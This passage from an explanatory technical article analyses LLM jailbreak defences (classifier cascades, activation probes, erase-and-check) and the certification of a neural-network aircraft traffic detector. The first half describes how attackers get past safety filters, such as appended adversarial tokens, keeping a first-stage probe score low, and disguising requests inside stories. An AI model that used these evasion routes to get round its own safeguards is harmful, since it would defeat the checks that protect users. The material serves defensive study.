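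The formula gives the average compute per exchange. An exchange that reaches the second stage uses c₁ + c₂ and takes longer, as in networks with early exits. The average also depends on the traffic and can rise without an attack. If many chemistry students use the model before an exam and p rises from 5.5% to 20%, the average compute rises by a factor of 3.6.

A probe can work in stages. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) extends the linear probe with more complex terms, which the system computes only if the simpler ones leave the case unclear. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends using probes as a first stage to flag exchanges for a check that takes more compute.

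The table compares the systems that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested. A serious bypass is an attack that got usable answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost | Serious bypasses found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
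| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute figures are relative to the first row, not to the guarded model. If separate classifiers add about 24% to the model's own compute, the last system adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

The saving is well supported, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the first system's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts. If attempts are independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in the model that the classifiers guarded and, for the later systems, in the questions and rewards. In the bounty programme, no single attack got either cascade to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But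 experts outside the programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the cascade that had no probe.

The final system's refusal rate was 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured on live traffic for their own version of the older design. Anthropic describes the drop as 87%, which is misleading because the original rate of 0.38% is not a comparable baseline. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The researchers measured the final rate over a month in which the system processed live traffic without affecting it, as the test crate does at CMS. The rate includes correct refusals, so it is an upper limit on wrongful ones.

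A cascade can miss attacks because its second stage checks only the inputs that the first stage flags. If the first stage flags 99% of attacks and the second recognises 95% of those, the cascade stops about 94%. An attacker who can keep the first stage's score low bypasses the second stage, however good it is. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn about this and note that nobody had attacked their probes directly. The later tests with human attackers did include the probe.

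### Very long prompts

Google uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on its Gemini models. This is difficult because people who defend computers ask similar questions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that distribution shift can make a probe useless, particularly when it is trained on short prompts and then used on very long ones.

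Suppose a probe gives a score of 5 to each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request and −1 to each of the 900,000 tokens of ordinary program code in the same prompt. The average score is −0.999, compared with −1 without the request. Taking the highest score finds the request, but a high score on any one of the 900,000 harmless tokens can then cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues prefer a probe that computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

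| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Probe with ten-token windows | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
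| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The window probe was trained only on short prompts, but it handles long ones about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Another type of probe did well after training on long prompts, but that training cost 22 times as much. However, the window probe misses twice as many attacks that another model has disguised as part of a story, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

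Attacks are rare, so if every flag led to a refusal, most refusals would be wrong. A cascade reduces these errors by having the probe decide which prompts are clearly attacks or clearly harmless and sending the rest, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty in these results is large. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. By the formula, a cascade that calls Flash for 8% of prompts costs at least a thirteenth as much as Flash, so the figure of a fiftieth must apply to a different threshold or to shorter prompts than average.

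### After a flag

A system can pass a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic planned to do this for some questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A false alarm then gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of none. The same report describes separate limits on questions about language-model research, which Anthropic applied without telling users and withdrew two days later, in June 2026. Anthropic now promises to notify users when it blocks or redirects a request. This is fairer and helps to measure errors, because users can't report a false alarm they never notice.

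Some monitors run after the model has answered, so they have no deadline. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, rates each exchange for later review. The system finds 78% of the conversations flagged by a classifier that uses more compute, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate would be far too high for blocking, since it is 20 times the share of traffic that the probe cascade refuses. The detection figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they do not include attacks that both miss.

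### Erase-and-check

All these detection rates come from samples of attacks that have already been tried. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) prove a result about untried attacks, in which an attacker adds tokens to a harmful prompt until a filter no longer recognises it.

In the simplest case, the attacker can only add tokens at the end of a prompt. Erase-and-check runs a base filter on the prompt it receives, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If the filter flags a harmful prompt P and the attacker appends at most d tokens to it, one of the versions checked is exactly P, so erase-and-check blocks the altered prompt.

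The theorem states this for a whole set of harmful prompts. If 1 stands for "blocked" and 0 for "passed", then for every α of at most d tokens

average of erase-and-check(P + α) ≥ average of filter(P).

The averages are over the harmful prompts P. If a filter recognises 92% of unaltered harmful prompts, the procedure that uses it therefore blocks at least 92% of them after any such addition. The proof does not need a definition of "harmful", because it uses the filter's classification of P. Like the proof for learned Bloom filters, it also does not depend on the filter's weights.

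The theorem assumes nothing about the filter, but its guarantee covers only the harmful prompts that the filter detects in their plain form. Kumar and colleagues found that the language model Llama 2 detected 92% of plain harmful prompts, while DistilBERT, a much smaller network that they had trained for the task, detected 100%. The 100% figure comes from only 120 prompts, so the rate for other harmful prompts could be a few points lower.

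An automated attack that appended 20 tokens got every harmful test prompt past the DistilBERT filter when the filter was used without erase-and-check. Adding erase-and-check with d = 20 guarantees that no appended text of that length can get any of these prompts through.

### The price of the guarantee

Covering 20 appended tokens takes 21 filter calls, one for the original prompt and 20 for the shortened ones. Other kinds of additions take many more, because the procedure doesn't know where the added tokens are. For a received prompt of 100 tokens, the numbers are:

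| Additions covered | Filter calls |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens anywhere | 166,751 |

The last figure is the number of ways to erase zero, one, two or three of 100 tokens (1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700).

Each call is also another chance for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 21 calls produce a false alarm for

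1 − 0.999²¹ ≈ 2.1%

of harmless prompts. With 166,751 calls, practically every harmless prompt would be blocked. To keep the total at 2%, the filter could make only about one error in 8 million calls.

Errors on nearly identical texts are not independent, so the actual increase is smaller. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts, and it still passed more than 98% of harmless prompts when they allowed for a block of up to 30 tokens anywhere in the prompt. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy fell faster as the number of calls grew. It passed 97% of harmless prompts when they allowed for 20 tokens at the end. Even DistilBERT wrongly refused almost 2% of harmless prompts, far more than the 0.05% that Anthropic reports for its own traffic, although the prompts in the two tests are not comparable.

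The running time grows quickly too. On a powerful graphics processor, the DistilBERT version took an average of 0.32 seconds per harmless prompt to cover two separate tokens anywhere in the prompt, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. Users would notice even the shortest of these delays and would not accept the longest. The calls are independent, so more processors could shorten the wait, but the total amount of computation would stay the same.

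Most of this computation goes to harmless users' prompts. Erase-and-check can stop at the first version that the filter flags, but it has to check every version of a harmless prompt. A cascade uses the least computation on prompts that look harmless, so it is practical for heavy traffic, while the general forms of erase-and-check are not.

Kumar and colleagues suggest shortcuts that don't provide the guarantee. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions detected more than 90% of prompts altered by the automated attack, in less than 0.03 seconds. Another shortcut repeatedly removes whichever token makes the rest look most harmful. It detected more than 94% after nine rounds, in under 0.06 seconds, and its running time doesn't depend on where the attacker put the tokens. These figures, like the other classifiers' detection rates, apply to the attack tested.

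For text added at the end of a prompt, the guarantee can be obtained with much less computation. A classifier that scores a prompt token by token, using only the text up to that point, scores every version shortened from the end in a single pass. If it blocks the prompt as soon as one score passes the threshold, added text of any length cannot reverse the decision, provided it does not change how the original prompt is split into tokens. Streaming classifiers and probes already work this way. Text placed before or inside the request can change every later score, so the guarantee again requires the long list of filter calls. Neither method guarantees anything if the attacker rewords the request itself.

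## An aircraft camera system before the regulator

Nobody can state exactly which prompts are harmful or, in terms of pixels, which images show an aircraft. An AI company decides for itself when its safety classifier is good enough to use, but an aviation authority has to approve equipment for civil aircraft. Daedalean, a Swiss company, has sought this approval for a neural network that finds other aircraft in camera images. Its product for aeroplanes, PilotEye, is meant to warn pilots of traffic that other systems miss. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, gives the example of a glider that does not broadcast its position.

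EASA and Daedalean first studied the problem in two joint projects. The first, from July 2019 to March 2020, examined a system that guides an aircraft to the runway by camera. The second, from July 2020 to May 2021, examined traffic detection. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes both projects and states that the report should not create any expectation of later approval.

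### The approval expected in early 2026

PilotEye runs Daedalean's network on hardware from the avionics manufacturer Avidyne. According to Future Transport-News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, Avidyne applied to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for approval in December 2021, with EASA checking the application in parallel.

The expected approval date has moved several times. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) gave the end of 2025 and reported that the authorities had completed two of four audits. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reported that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, later said an AI traffic detector might receive approval early in 2026,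 but it does not name the product. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected a system that warns of runway overruns to be approved first.

There appears to be no public report that either authority had approved the traffic detector by early October 2026. In a paper for a conference in September, EASA (2026) lists its guidance, research and proposed rules on AI but no approved system. An approval could still exist, but Daedalean and EASA would both have good reason to announce one. ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026) reports that the Destinus group bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs and plans to continue the civil work alongside military uses.

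Without an approval, nobody outside the project can see what evidence the authorities would accept. AIN reports that Daedalean seeks approval at level C, the middle of five criticality levels. CAPA adds that EASA expects the safety assessment to continue once the detector is in service.

### Why there is no formula for a visible aircraft

For ACAS Xu, a range for each of the five inputs describes a set of encounters, and a solver can check all of them. Pixel ranges are harder to relate to encounters because a small movement of the aircraft can change some pixels by a large amount. Suppose a dark aircraft has a brightness of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the sky behind it has a brightness of 200. If the aircraft moves one pixel to the right, the pixels along its left and right edges change by 150. A proof that the network still detects the aircraft when every pixel changes by up to 2 does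 not cover this movement.

Allowing larger changes does not solve the problem. If every pixel may change by up to 150, the permitted images include one with the aircraft replaced by sky. The network should not report an aircraft in that image, so it would be wrong to require the same answer for every permitted image. Solvers can therefore prove at most that small changes to one image do not affect the answer. Such a proof cannot cover a different aircraft, a cloudy background or a low sun.

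Landing guidance is somewhat easier to specify. The runway's position is known, so engineers can calculate where its corners should appear in an image taken from a given point and state the permitted error in pixels or metres. For traffic detection, they can record the position of the other aircraft during test flights. Both methods give the right answer for recorded images, but neither provides a rule for every possible image.

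The size of the images also determines what hardware the system needs. An aircraft with a wingspan of 10 metres, seen from 3 km away by a camera with 4,000 pixels across 60 degrees, is about 13 pixels wide. If the two aircraft approach each other at 100 metres per second, the pilot has 30 seconds before they meet. Reducing the image to a quarter of its width would save computation, but the aircraft would then be only about 3 pixels wide.

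A full-size image of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has 12 million pixels. A first layer that applies 16 filters to the 3 × 3 pixels around each point, in three colours, needs 432 multiply-adds per pixel, or 5.2 billion in total. The 100 MHz processor from the first section would take more than 100 seconds for this layer alone. Cima and colleagues therefore expect such systems to need complex hardware, and their report has an appendix on graphics processors, whose execution times are hard to bound.

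### What flight hours and test images can show

Without a proof, the evidence has to come from tests. If a system fails with probability p in each hour and the hours are independent, the probability that it runs for N hours without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/N. After N hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/N.

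For large aeroplanes, the permitted failure rate depends on how severe the consequences are. The last column shows how long 100 aircraft would take to collect the necessary hours if each flew 1,000 hours a year.

| Consequences | Permitted rate per hour | Hours without failure | Time for 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 years |
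| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 30,000 years |

Testing for 1,200 hours without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below one per 400 hours. The count of hours starts again when engineers retrain the network, unless they can show that the new version is at least as good.

Engineers can reduce the test hours needed by focusing on encounters with other aircraft. If another aircraft comes dangerously close once in 100 hours, the detector can miss one such aircraft in 1,000 and still meet the target for major consequences. Showing this takes 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. But the encounters must resemble those in normal flying, and staged encounters probably take place in good weather with only a few types of aircraft.

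Recorded images provide many more samples. For n independent images, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured error rate can be from the true one:

P(|true rate − measured rate| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

With a million images and 95% confidence, t is about 0.14%. A network with a measured error rate of 0.1% could therefore have a true rate of up to 0.24%. At ten images a second, an error rate of 0.14% would mean about 50 errors an hour. Reducing t to 0.014% would take 100 million images.

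Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose limit because it doesn't use the fact that errors are rare. If the network makes no errors on a million images, the 3/N rule gives a much tighter limit of 3 in a million. A bigger problem is that both results assume the images are independent. A camera that takes ten images a second produces a million in 28 hours, and successive images are almost identical. If those 28 hours contain 500 encounters, the evidence is closer to 500 independent samples than to a million, and for 500 samples Hoeffding's inequality gives a t of about 6%.

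The engineers must also have chosen the network before they looked at the test results. If they test 100 networks on the same million images and pick the best, t rises from 0.14% to 0.20%. Cima and colleagues warn that such comparisons need careful control.

Training images can't replace test images. To apply the same inequality to training images, engineers have to allow for every network that training could have produced. A network with a million 8-bit weights has 2⁸'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, which raises t to 167%. This limit is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Better theories give lower figures, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that, according to EASA's own guidance, such limits are usually too loose for large networks.

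### Tracking, second sensors and input monitors

The network does not have to be right about every image, because a tracker can combine successive images and report an aircraft once the network has found it in, say, three out of five. If the network misses the aircraft in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the tracker fails to report it in only 0.9% of cases.

But the network may miss an aircraft in all five images for the same reason, such as a white cloud behind a white aircraft. Suppose this happens in 5% of encounters, and the network misses about 5.3% of images in the others. It still misses 10% of images on average, but the tracker now fails in 5.1% of encounters, almost six times as many.

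A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons. If a camera and a radio receiver each miss 1% of aircraft independently, both miss the same aircraft once in 10,000 cases. But AOPA's glider transmits nothing for the receiver to pick up, so only the camera can detect it and the miss rate is 1% again. A second camera would face the same sun and clouds, and a second network trained on the same images may have the same weaknesses. The pilot is a further safeguard, but a low sun can dazzle the pilot and the camera at the same time. EASA also warns that people may trust such systems too much.

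An input monitor checks whether the current image resembles the data engineers used to measure the error rate. Cima and colleagues consider this check essential for any guarantee on new data. A monitor may detect fog or a dirty lens and warn the pilot not to rely on the system. It is much less likely to help when a small aircraft blends into an ordinary landscape, because the image as a whole looks normal.

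Engineers can also limit the operational design domain, for example to daylight and good visibility, so that the tests have fewer conditions to cover. There may still be too many combinations. Ten conditions with five possible values each, such as the sun's height, the background and the type of aircraft, have almost 9.8 million combinations, so a set of one million images can't include them all. EASA's approach depends on a clear definition of the domain, but according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), developers get no further guidance on how to write one.

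These measures can make a detector much safer. But engineers have to show how often the safeguards fail together, and this takes the same kind of test data as the original claim.

### What learning assurance adds to DO-178C

DO-178C relies on links from requirements to code and on coverage measures, neither of which reveals much about a network's weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage of a neural network, even if all the weights are random.

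EASA's approach is learning assurance, a set of planned steps to find and correct errors in the data and the training. Conventional development follows a V-shaped process, from requirements down to code and back up through testing. The first project with Daedalean added a second V for the learned component, forming a W. Engineers collect and check the data, train the model and test it. They then convert it for the aircraft's hardware, test it again, and check that they used the data correctly throughout.

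EASA's concept paper of March 2024, known as Issue 02, turns these steps into numbered objectives. They include:

| Objective | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Data that meet stated standards of completeness and accuracy |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Suitable performance measures and results on independent data |
| LM-04 | A numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs |
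| LM-06 | Evidence that conversion for the aircraft does not degrade the model |
| LM-10 | Verification of the trained model against its requirements |
| IMP-11 | The same verification for the model on the aircraft |

A camera system can meet LM-10 only for the images in its test set, and any limit under LM-04 depends on how representative and independent those images are. The statistical results therefore mean little without the rules about data.

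EASA will at first accept only components at level C or below that were trained in advance on labelled examples. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a developer cannot claim a lower level just because the network is one part of a larger system. This rule is stricter than ASTM's practice for run-time assurance, which lets engineers concentrate the strictest checks on the protective components around a learned function.

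### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has started with individual projects instead of general guidance. For each one, the developer and the FAA agree on the necessary evidence in a document called an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude and replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function is at level D, one level below the traffic detector.

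The FAA approved the issue paper, and Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that learned components can pass the existing process. The approval is an important step because it settles how Collins can show compliance, but it does not cover a finished product. The case is also weak evidence about cameras, because the original algorithm can calculate a reference answer for any altitude problem.

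The FAA will initially consider only models that stop learning before they enter service. It expects developers to set requirements for six characteristics of the finished model: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside the intended domain, its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small input changes, and the completeness of its data. The FAA worries that the planned industry standard, ED-324, emphasizes the development process too much and the resulting model too little.

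This concern is reasonable, because a careful process can still produce a bad network. But tests of the finished network cannot replace checks on the process. Only the development records can show whether the test images were kept out of training. If they were not, the measured error rate could be far too low.

### Rules that are still drafts

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposed rules cover systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2), according to Unmanned Airspace. A detector that only alerts the pilot would belong to Level 1. AVweb reported on 10 September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

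EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The new version adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also covers advanced automation (Level 3), where a human may be far away or absent. These additions do not solve the problem of producing enough evidence for the traffic detector, a Level 1 system.

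The joint industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the planned publication date, after about 1,800 comments in a first ballot. EUROCAE has since moved the target to 31 December 2026. The collection of worked examples, once planned for the second quarter of 2026, is now targeted for 30 June 2027. The first version of the standard will cover only supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and will exclude learning during operation.

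Developers do not have to wait for these documents, because EASA can set special conditions for a single project. But each developer then has to negotiate separately what evidence is required, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that differences between the FAA and EASA could force developers to do much of the work twice.

### Do Safety Nets meet EASA's objectives by construction?

A Safety Net stores a correction for every grid point where the network disagrees with its reference table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* claims that this design meets several of EASA's objectives by construction. The study lists LM-04, LM-10 and IMP-11 as the most important of these and about eight others as by-products. The researchers made this mapping themselves and do not report that EASA has accepted it.

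The claim is strongest for LM-10. If the table is the requirement, comparing the combined system with every entry is a complete verification, which no test set of images could provide. But the comparison cannot reveal mistakes in the table itself.

For LM-04, the study argues that the gap between known and new inputs is exactly zero. This is true on the grid, but engineers still have to assess the error from rounding the aircraft's position to it. Proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into a limit that developers estimate in advance and one they confirm afterwards. The study claims only the second for Safety Nets and acknowledges that existing theory is too loose for the first when networks are large.

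IMP-11 concerns the model on the aircraft's hardware, while the published comparison ran on a workstation. Because the two machines may round differently, engineers would have to repeat the comparison on the aircraft's computer or prove that both give identical outputs. Repeating it should be practical, since at 1 millisecond per grid point it would take about 36 minutes for the horizontal system, HCAS, and about 10 hours for the vertical one, VCAS.

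A Safety Net leaves other objectives open, however the network behaves. It does not show that pilots will understand the advisories, and it cannot make the advice more stable than the table, which may change abruptly between neighbouring points. The criticality level may be an even greater obstacle. EASA does not yet accept learned components at the two highest levels, and a wrong ACAS X advisory could be catastrophic, according to the study. A Safety Net could therefore meet every objective on the list and still be ineligible for approval.

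The method also cannot work for the traffic detector, because it requires the right answer for every possible input. Even at 10 by 10 pixels, there are about 10²⁴¹ possible greyscale images, too many for any table to hold their answers.
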